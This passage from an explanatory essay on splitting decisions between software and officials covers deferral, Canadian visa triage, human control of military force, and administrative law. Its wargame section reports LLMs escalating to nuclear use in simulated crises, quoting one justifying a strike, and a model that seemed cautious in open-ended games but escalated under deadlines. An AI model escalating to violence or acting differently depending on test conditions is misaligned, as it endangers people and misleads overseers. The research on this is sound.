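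In their worked example, the person can distinguish four kinds of case. One kind always has the same right answer, so she handles it perfectly. But it is so different from the other three that including it in the training data makes the machine less accurate on them. With a machine built for all four kinds, the team's average squared error is 54.5. A machine built only for the three kinds she hands over cuts that to about 5.3, although it would do worse than the first machine if it worked alone. By the same logic, an agency whose caseworkers always keep psychiatric claims should consider leaving those claims out of the training data, and it shouldn't choose between suppliers by their machines' overall accuracy.

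Finding the best division of cases between the machine and people is computationally intractable in general. A designer can instead release a general-purpose machine, see which cases people give it, retrain it on those, and repeat. This process can settle on a poor division, though in Greenwood and colleagues' simulations it often came close to the best one. Their evidence comes only from theory and simulation, and their model assumes that people know where the machine outperforms them.

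The results also apply when software passes cases to officials. The officials are then the delegates, and the agency should train them for the cases they will actually receive. That conflicts with newcomers' need to decide ordinary claims first, so an agency may have to keep some routine files back from the software for teaching.

### Narrowing the options

Software can also share a decision with a person by removing the worst options and leaving the person to choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built such a system for a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and on each turn the player picks one burning tile to put out before the fire spreads.

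An AI agent scores every possible move from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only moves that score close to the best one. A setting called ε determines how close the scores must be. At 0 the player gets essentially one move, and at 1 every move is available. With ε at 0.1, for example, moves scoring 1.00, 0.95 and 0.92 would normally be available, and a move scoring 0.70 would be excluded. A small random boost to the lower-ranked scores makes results change smoothly as ε changes, which helps a search procedure find the best value of ε without testing every value equally.

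In the experiment, 1,600 participants each played ten games. At the best setting, near 0.1, they did 29.65% better than people playing without help, on a measure that counts the tiles that catch fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone, a small but notable gain because the agent was much better than unaided players. Players didn't have to judge when to trust the software, because they couldn't pick the moves it had ruled out.

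Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and doubt that one such task can show whether the method works elsewhere. A benefit office would differ in at least two ways. First, the game shows within minutes how much forest has burned, so the designers could tune ε on thousands of results, whereas an agency may wait years to learn that it should have paid a claim. Second, the gain is an average over many games. If the software removes the only lawful answer to an unusual claim, a caseworker who recognises that answer can't give it. The office would need to let her restore options, but then she would again have to judge when to trust the software.

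### Software may approve, only an official may refuse

Under a one-sided rule, software may approve a case but not refuse it, while an official may do either. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) applies this rule to visitor visas. IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026) dates the practice to 2018, when the department began using statistical models to sort online applications from China and India. IRCC added a model for all other countries in January 2022.

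Each application for a temporary resident visa to Canada must pass two tests. Eligibility concerns the visit itself, such as whether the applicant has enough money and is likely to go home. Admissibility concerns security and criminal records. The software approves the eligibility of routine applications, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's finding on eligibility. All other applications go to an officer for a full review. A typical routine applicant has visited Canada before, and the routine group includes some people whom the department approved in the past ten years, as IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains.

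Two sets of rules determine what counts as routine. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's account based partly on released government files, describes how the department made them for China. Officers in Beijing wrote the first set from statistics and experience. Software produced the second by trying millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and keeping those that reliably went with approval or refusal. The result is a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that leads each application to one group. Das and colleagues report that outside reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but that the department kept the tree because people can follow how it sorts applications.

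A good argument for such a rule is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that refusing a genuine visitor does three units of harm, admitting someone who doesn't qualify does one, and a review counts as 0.1. Suppose also that the software gets 10% of the files in question wrong and officers get 5% wrong.

- **The software would approve.** Its expected harm is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. An officer's errors would cost at least 0.05, so a review saves at most 0.05, which is less than its price. The approval should stand.
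- **The software would refuse.** Its expected harm is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. An officer's errors would cost at most 0.15, so a review saves at least 0.15, which is more than its price. The file should go to an officer.

The software's confidence is the same in both cases, but only one should go to a person. This argument doesn't justify a complete ban on refusals by software, however. If the error rate for some group of refusals were only 1%, the expected harm would be 0.03, less than the 0.1 assigned to a review, so even a perfect review would not be worthwhile. A complete ban needs another basis, such as IRCC's description of officers as accountable for refusals. Some laws also restrict automated refusals regardless of error rates.

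An officer checks the admissibility of every applicant for a Canadian visa, perhaps because admitting one dangerous person may be much worse than turning away a harmless one. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) is less strict with the electronic travel authorisation, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying. In some of these cases, it lets software give the final approval, including the decision that the applicant is admissible.

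### How a one-sided rule can be unfair

Software that never refuses anyone can still leave one group with more refusals than another. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, all of whom qualify. The software approves 800 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Officers review the rest and wrongly refuse 6% of them, whichever group they come from. The first group then has 12 wrongful refusals and the second has 42. More people in the second group also have to wait for a review.

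A system that automates only approvals may still substantially affect people's rights. Yet Das and colleagues report that Canada's official impact assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only positive findings.

The gap between groups can come from the training data. A model trained on past decisions learns whom officers approved, which may differ from who deserved approval. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Study permits are a separate programme, and those figures don't show bias in the visitor visa models. But if officers had been similarly biased against some visitor visa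 applicants, a model trained on their decisions would seldom class similar applicants as routine.

Training on past decisions also undermines the hand-off formula. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says the department checks whether its tools' results are consistent with those of full human reviews. This is a sensible test of whether the software imitates officers. But because the test treats officers' decisions as correct, it can't show how often they are wrong, so it can't be used to estimate *h*.

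A third kind of bias could arise if officers know an application's risk tier, which Meurrens Law suspects may sway them. As precautions, officers see neither the rules nor the software's analysis, according to Das and colleagues, and IRCC trains them that a missing automatic approval is no reason to refuse. Even so, an officer who opens a file with eligibility still undecided can guess that the software did not find it routine. For visitor records, which cover people already in Canada, IRCC reports that officers approve most of the applications the tool sends them, so being passed to an officer doesn't amount to refusal. Officers might still approve even more if they couldn't guess how the software had sorted the files.

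New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether the visa triage produces uneven outcomes. The department could test for some of these problems by withholding automatic approval from a random share of routine applications and mixing them, unmarked, with the other applications officers review. The officers' refusals would show which automatic approvals they would have disputed. If they refused routine applicants more often than officers who can see an automatic approval do, the difference would measure how much the software's finding sways officers.

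## Why national security decisions are said to need a person, and the objections

The hand-off formula suits visas and benefit claims because an agency can count the mistakes in thousands of old files. Nobody can do that for a decision to go to war. A government has only a handful of past wars to study, it never learns how the alternative would have turned out, and its ministers may disagree about which error would be worse. Many officers, lawyers and campaigners therefore want a rule that a person must decide, whatever the software's measured accuracy.

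People who argue that national security decisions need a person give five main reasons. First, these decisions depend on values and context. Second, the cases are rare, and an enemy is trying to mislead whoever decides. Third, somebody has to answer for the result. Fourth, people decide more slowly than machines, which holds back escalation. Fifth, a machine has neither the moral standing nor the political authority to kill.

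National security covers very different decisions. A cabinet decides whether to start a war, a president whether to use a nuclear weapon, and an officer which target to attack. A ship's defences may control the timing of fire, within limits set by a commander. A reason for requiring a person can be decisive for starting a war but nearly worthless for firing an interceptor.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

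The law of war forbids an attack when the civilian harm an officer expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it provides no formula for weighing one against the other. If the Tripoli headquarters on the sample target card is directing attacks on a besieged town, many commanders would accept a risk to twelve civilians to damage it. Few would accept the same risk if a ceasefire were due to start in the morning.

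Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that close combat needs human judgement. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He says soldiers work out which from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) similarly claims that autonomous weapons can't understand subtle clues to what people intend.

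However, reading intentions is mostly prediction. Whether the child is planting a bomb is a matter of fact, and better sensors and models may one day establish it more reliably than a frightened 20-year-old can. But they cannot determine how much risk to the child a patrol may accept to protect itself.

A critic may answer that a commander could settle even that in advance, as in the points system that the US Air Force officers proposed. Armies already do something like this when they require a more senior officer to approve any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Software would apply that number consistently, which tired officers may not.

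Like the points, though, such a number fits only the circumstances its author had in mind. If the enemy moves its staff out of the headquarters overnight, the limit stays at twelve deaths even though most of the military advantage of striking it has gone. A programmer could add rules for that, for the ceasefire and for a wedding next door, but could never cover every case. So a person has to set the limits and follow events closely enough to change those limits when necessary. A person need not approve each shot if the limits cover a small area and a short time, in which little can change.

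### Rare cases and a deceptive enemy

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet Union's new missile-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

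Some invented numbers show why his reasoning was sound. Say the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, the satellites would detect 99% of real attacks, and they gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then the chance that an alarm was real was

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%.

If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 1 in 5,000.

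A computer could do this sum instantly, but only if somebody had first thought to ask how large a real attack should look. Petrov thought of it while the sirens were going. His job was to tell others what the warning meant, which belongs to the analysis stage of a decision. He would not have ordered a launch himself. If he had reported the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have been in the loop, but with a false report and only minutes to act on it.

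One good call doesn't prove that people are reliable in such cases. Earlier that month, Soviet officers had mistaken a Korean airliner for a spy plane, and a fighter pilot shot it down on their orders, killing all 269 people aboard. The false alarm is famous partly because it ended well, and another officer on the same shift might have believed the satellite warning.

Each decision to go to war also typically involves a new enemy, so records of the last decision may mislead, as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War*. Advice from software is also impossible to check afterwards, because if it classifies troop movements as preparation for an invasion and a government strikes first, nobody can tell whether the invasion would have happened. Müller and his co-authors contrast this with code-making, where a failure eventually shows because the enemy reads the messages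 and acts on them.

These arguments against relying on software also apply to people. A prime minister has usually never started a war before, gets no better feedback than the software does, and may be very confident and wrong, as American and British leaders were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Cummings holds that expertise depends on long practice under varied conditions, and by that standard hardly anyone is an expert at going to war.

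Because such cases are rare, nobody can demonstrate that a machine decides them better than people do, though this doesn't show that people decide them well. The lack of proof matters a great deal when the decision is irreversible. People also have options that a program asked for a probability may lack, such as telephoning the other side, sending someone to look, or delaying the decision. Interceptors are different because engineers can fire them at test targets repeatedly and count the misses, although a new enemy decoy can make some of those results out of date.

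### Who answers for the result

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow asked who could be held responsible when there is no pilot. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and nobody who builds a learning system can foresee everything it will learn. The commander who sent the aircraft didn't choose the column and couldn't have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Because fighting justly requires that somebody can be, he argued that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

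Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, worry about a similar gap. They cite an old IBM training manual's rule that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders stay responsible for any weapon they use. An officer who fires unguided rockets into a town can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which house they would hit. He is reckless in the same way if he releases a weapon among civilians when he can't predict its behaviour. Wood reasons similarly in proposing to make one handler responsible for each system.

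The reply works well for reckless commanders but less well for careful ones. Suppose a careful commander sends a weapon that has passed its tests over desert where only enemy tanks should be, and it attacks a surrendering column. Her defenders would call this an accident, like a bomb going astray because of a jammed fin. Sparrow's supporters could answer that a jammed fin doesn't select targets. The two sides disagree about whether a program's selection of a target is a choice that somebody must answer for, or a malfunction that calls for an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit against the manufacturer.

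Requiring a person to approve every strike makes someone answerable for it, but that person may be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. After both, much of the blame fell on the operators who had to take over from failing automation. An officer who gets a few seconds to approve each target is in a similar position. Investigators can punish the officer for approving a strike, but they learn almost nothing from the approval about why the strike happened.

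Müller and colleagues add another group that investigators tend to miss, the integrators who work between the developers and the users. Integrators fit the software into a command structure, decide what appears on the screen, and train officers to read it. After a failure, the paper says, people commonly blame either faulty design or user error. But if an officer misunderstood a confidence score because nobody had explained it, much of the fault lies with the integrators.

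The need for someone answerable is therefore a reason to assign blame according to control. An officer who approves a strike should have the time, information and power to refuse it. If the officer doesn't, the blame should go to whoever made that decision. For a weapon that times its own shots, the answerable person can be the commander who chose the weapon, the place and the hours of operation, because the commander had real control through those choices.

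### Whether human delay limits escalation

When two armed forces use machines to respond to each other, an exchange can escalate within seconds, before anyone has considered whether it should. A person who takes ten minutes to decide gives everyone time to find out whether the first shot was a mistake. Petrov's case fits this argument, because his doubts allowed time to pass and no missiles arrived.

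Researchers can't stage real nuclear crises to test the idea, so several have had large language models play the leaders in simulated ones. The results have become a main piece of evidence for keeping people in charge.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023 in games involving eight fictional nations. In each game, one model controlled all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model with each of three openings (neutral, after an invasion, and after a cyberattack). They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

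No model's score fell significantly during the games. In the neutral opening, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7%, and justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." However, this version lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

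These games had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

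For 16 of 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than people to let the AI weapon find targets, yet all three models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon. Oddly, it made no significant difference to the models' choices whether the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that would be a serious defect in a tool for testing arguments.

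Even the teams of human experts that had first tried to calm the situation turned aggressive in the second round 65% of the time. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, and GPT-4o did so 86%.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's move. The action didn't have to match the intention. The 30 available actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a score that the models couldn't see. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three thresholds.

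| Model | 450 or more: tactical nuclear use | 850 or more: threat of strategic strikes | 1,000: all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation had randomly replaced its choice with a more severe one to mimic an accident. Gemini chose all-out war once on purpose. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

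The figure most often repeated from this work, 95%, is used for two different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats, while Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* uses it for games in which a side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne gives 95% for both. But he counts every action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, and merely threatening strategic strikes scores 850. In one game Claude chose that threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". Some of the games he counted may therefore have involved nuclear threats but no use of nuclear weapons.

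Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was so restrained that it lost every time to the other models, and it reached the threshold for tactical use in 17% of games. In games with a deadline, it reached that threshold every time and won 75%. Testers who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

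### What the simulated crises leave out

The rules of a game can produce escalation regardless of the player's character. In Payne's simulation, no real people died, and the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory. A large enough lead won the game. A model's failure to ever concede may therefore reflect indifference to nuclear war, or it may reflect a strategy for winning. Payne did not run the same game with human players, so his results can't show that people would have done better.

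A model's instructions and settings can also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and its few nuclear attacks stopped. The score fell by 48% when they lowered the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

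This is a fair objection to the view that escalation is a fixed trait of these systems, but it is less convincing as a reassurance. The experiment used one small model, run ten times per setting, and the model's score still rose during the games. If fewer than 50 added words can change a model's conduct that much, whoever writes the instructions is making a strategic decision, possibly without realising it.

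Models may also behave differently because they are told they are playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by telling their models that the consequences were real.

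No one has yet established why the models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they shrink, and that models learn from this writing. Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes, suspects that models don't understand stakes as people do. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and still call the source of the escalation unknown.

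None of these experiments tested the effect of human delay, which would require comparing the same crisis with and without a person who can pause it. The results do give good reason not to give a language model authority over force in a crisis, since its restraint in one setting was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Payne says that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to act as advisers, but an adviser can still hurry a person. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing systems could speed up escalation, amplify people's blind spots and overload them with information, even while people nominally remain in charge.

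Some strategists would argue that a threat to retaliate may be more believable if no nervous leader can call it off. Payne cites survey experiments in which automated nuclear threats seemed to have this advantage. An enemy who believes the threat may never attack. But this credibility comes from removing the person who might recognise a false alarm, such as sunlight on a cloud mistaken for a missile launch.

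### Dignity and elected authority

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. On this view, a state that kills someone owes that person at least the attention of a human who could have shown mercy. Ramos describes systems that strip people of their distinguishing features and turn them into data. For Zampaglione and colleagues, the most pressing question is whether a machine may ever decide by itself to take a life.

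It is hard to say what a requirement to give victims individual attention and respect would rule out. An artillery crew firing at a map reference gives its victims no individual attention, and neither does a landmine. A human killer may act from hatred, which is hardly more respectful than killing by machine. If a machine killed fewer bystanders, the people it spared would also deserve consideration.

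A defender can accept that artillery is bad in this respect and still refuse to make things worse. She can also point out that a soldier who sees raised hands can stop, and that a state that removes the soldier removes that chance of surrender unless its machine can recognise the gesture and hold fire. This version of the argument is more modest and easier to apply. It covers weapons aimed at people, but not software that shoots down a missile. On this view, a commander who approves a long list of coordinates without asking who is there also acts wrongly, because he has given none of those people any attention.

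The argument from political authority is about who may order violence. In a democracy, soldiers may kill because elected leaders have authorised them to, through orders passed down a chain of command. Voters can remove the leaders, and the leaders can dismiss the officers.

However, delegation already makes this chain long. A minister approves rules for opening fire, and eventually a 19-year-old private applies them at a checkpoint. A program that applied the same rules exactly might follow the minister's wishes more faithfully than the private does. But the private can see when the rules have stopped making sense and can ask his sergeant. That advantage has more to do with judgement than with democracy, and it matters less when the task is narrow.

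The argument from authority is much stronger for the decision to go to war, because voters have chosen particular people to make that decision, and delegating it would defeat the purpose of electing them. The argument applies whether or not those people make the decision well, but it does not apply in countries with unelected leaders.

### When waiting for a person costs more

A general rule that a person must approve every use of force would sometimes get people killed. A missile that skims the sea at 900 metres a second and first appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away arrives 30 seconds later. If eight come at once and an officer has to approve each interception, she has less than four seconds for each, and less still once the interceptors' flight time is subtracted. She can make a real decision earlier, when she judges whether an attack is likely enough to switch the defences to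 automatic. After that she is at best "on the loop", able to monitor the system and override it.

Jamming creates a different problem, because an enemy can stop a drone that needs its operator's approval from firing by cutting the radio link. Designers can program the drone to respond by flying home, attacking only the target that the operator approved before the link failed, or finding a new target by itself. The second option keeps the choice of target with a person and leaves only the timing to the machine. It works better for a bridge than for a lorry, which may have picked up passengers since the operator approved the attack.

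Some fear that an adversary won't wait for a person to decide. If approving a strike takes ten minutes and the enemy's launchers move every six, the strike will always come too late. Zhao told Jacobs that extremely short timelines give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. That is surely true, but it is a weaker argument for relying on AI, because each side hurries in response to the other, and both might be safer if neither automated. The argument also mixes up different decisions. An army can gain a lot from hitting a launcher four minutes sooner, but a government rarely gains anything from starting a war that much earlier.

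The last objection is that people make lethal mistakes as well. Zampaglione and colleagues describe drone crews whose fatigue, distress and mental overload slow their reactions and lead to errors. Ramos gives an example from his own experience in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

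Ramos argues for human judgement even though his own failed in this example. He says software should have informed him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that he should still have decided. This is reasonable, but all his inputs agreed that day, so software with only those inputs would probably have reached the same conclusion. To do better, it would have needed information he lacked, such as the exact position of every Ranger, and with that he might have made the right decision himself. Ramos limits his claim to close combat on the ground. He grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where conditions are less confusing.

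### Which reasons apply to which decisions

| Reason | Going to war | Using a nuclear weapon | Choosing a target | Timing a shot within set limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and context | Strong | Strong | Strong wherever civilians may be near | Applies to setting the limits |
| Rare cases, deceptive enemy | Strong | Strong | Varies: armies meet many radars and few disguised headquarters | Weak if engineers can test it often |
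| Someone answerable | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the officer has time to refuse | The commander who set the limits can answer |
| Delay limits escalation | Strong, unless an attack has begun | Strong | Moderate | Often reversed, because delay can kill |
| Dignity | Strong | Strong | Strong when the target is a person | None against missiles; some against people |
| Elected authority | Strong | Strong | Works through delegation | Works through delegation |

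All the reasons for requiring a person apply to the decision to go to war, and the need for speed is seldom an objection. Software can still gather and test the evidence, but ministers need to know what that evidence is based on, because nobody will be able to check the conclusion later.

Nuclear use is a harder case because a leader who believes that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide. One option is to automate the reply. Another is to keep some weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, such as on submarines, so that a leader can wait to see whether anything lands. The second option gives a person more time to judge correctly, and Petrov's false alarm is a good reason to prefer it.

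Most of the dispute is about targets, and much of it depends on where choosing a target ends and timing a shot begins. If a commander orders a machine to destroy any air-defence radar that switches on inside a particular stretch of desert in the next two hours, she leaves it little to decide except the timing. She can know roughly what is there and what she is risking. An order to destroy any military vehicle in a province during the next month is worded similarly and might use the same software, but it lets the machine choose the targets. After the order is given, vehicles will park beside schools, crews will surrender, and the front will move, and nobody will weigh the harm again before the machine fires.

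## What laws and military rules reserve to people

To keep part of a decision with people, civil law mostly specifies a type of decision and requires an official to make it. Military policy mostly sets conditions for the equipment, for instance that it must let a commander exercise judgement, and leaves open how much she exercises.

Laws that reserve decisions to officials and rules about a system's design each have a typical weakness. If the law reserves refusals to officials, a claimant can ask a court to annul one that software issued alone, but the agency may be able to comply by having a caseworker click to approve each refusal. A design rule can require a weapon's screen to give the operator enough information to decide, but a weapon that met the rule in testing still complies when an officer uses it without thinking.

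### Discretion as the dividing line in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a binding decision in an individual case only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment exists where the law uses an open term and the courts largely accept the authority's view of how it applies, as they do with an examiner's grade.

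When a town charges households for waste collection by bin size, the size determines the bill, so software can send it if a law permits. If the law states that the town "may" close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules, the town can choose between closure, a warning and a deadline for repairs. An official has to make that choice, even if software could predict very accurately what officials usually choose. German courts can annul a decision because the authority never exercised its discretion, even if it could lawfully have reached the same outcome.

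This line is fairly clear, but it depends on a decision's legal form, not its difficulty. A disability benefit is often an entitlement, which the agency must pay to anyone who meets the conditions. The warehouse worker's claim might therefore involve no discretion, even though somebody still has to work out whether she can hold a job. Waiving a five-euro late fee may be discretionary and need an official, even though little is at stake.

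Germany has a separate provision for social benefits, Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which fits her claim better. It permits full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the agency to consider relevant facts she reports that the automated process would miss. This is in effect a statutory hand-off rule. Neither provision stops software from drafting a decision that an official then makes.

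### What an official owes the person affected

These rules rest on duties that mostly predate computers. One is the duty to keep an open mind. English courts let an authority with discretion adopt a policy, provided it will still listen to anyone with something new to say. An authority that uses software to apply its policy without exception breaches this duty unless somebody can take unusual cases out of the queue.

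Governments also have a duty to hear people before harming them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The court thought written submissions were unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively. It also required the decision-maker to state the reasons and evidence for the decision. Reasons make an appeal possible, because a claimant who knows only her score can't show what was wrong with it, and a tribunal has little to review.

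German law relaxes some of these duties for decisions issued by automatic equipment. The authority may skip the hearing, and may leave out the reasons where the circumstances don't call for them. This is tolerable for a waste bill but would be much less so for closing a restaurant, which helps explain why discretionary decisions stay with officials.

Arguably, none of this requires a person at every decision, because software can attach reasons to each letter and an agency can provide a human hearing on appeal. This argument is sound where an error is easy to reverse, but weaker where someone has to live without the benefit until the appeal.

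Requiring a human mental process behind each decision can also hurt the citizen, as in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. An official had typed details into a template and sent the letter without checking its wording. The office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that it had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. The third judge dissented, noting that decisions made without such a process were becoming common.

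### How much reliance makes a decision automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Governments mostly need the last exception. Under the other two, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

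Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities advise that a token signature doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. On that reading, if the officer who glances at the top-ranked option and accepts it were deciding benefit claims, his review would probably not be enough to take those decisions outside the article.

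In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to the scoring that precedes a decision. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, about the score it had given her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have owed her no explanation, because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

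By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could be making automated decisions when its caseworkers rely heavily on a supplier's risk score, even if a caseworker signs every letter. The judgment concerned contracts, so it is less certain how far it applies to government. It is also hard to say how much reliance is too much, because caseworkers who agree with the score 98% of the time may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the score may be accurate.

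### Requirements that rise with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, ties the official's role to the harm a decision could do. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, which is then placed at one of four levels based on the answers. At level I the effects are minor, brief and reversible, and at level IV they are very serious and permanent. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV. The duty to explain a decision also grows with the level.

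The Canadian levels measure *L* in the hand-off formula, the harm of an error, and ignore how likely the software and the official are to make one. That is defensible for a rule that has to cover hundreds of systems, most of which have no reliable error rates. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the department that wants the system fills it in. Canada's low rating of its visa software's effect on rights came from such a questionnaire.

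The US Office of Management and Budget uses a single threshold instead of levels. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must test these systems, train their operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer human review and an appeal. The memorandum doesn't reserve the decision to a person. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after giving written reasons, and the memorandum excludes national security systems.

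According to MeriTalk, the Department of Homeland Security's Directive 139-08 forbids officials to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil enforcement penalties or denials of government benefits. Using AI to translate or transcribe doesn't count as sole reliance. A 2026 revision kept the ban but allowed the chief AI officer to waive "any requirement", including those on prohibited uses, after coordinating with other officials and documenting the reasons.

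The revision also changed when human oversight is required. The January 2025 version required it for any AI used in significant or final agency decisions, while the new version requires it for high-impact uses. The new rule is probably narrower, since software that contributes only a little to a final decision no longer requires oversight.

A waiver can't override a statute, a regulation or government-wide policy, so a benefits law that guarantees a hearing would still apply. But the department itself made the ban on sole reliance, and one of its officials can now suspend it. A claimant in Germany has stronger protection under section 35a, because the authority can't waive an act of parliament.

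### A civil rule about design

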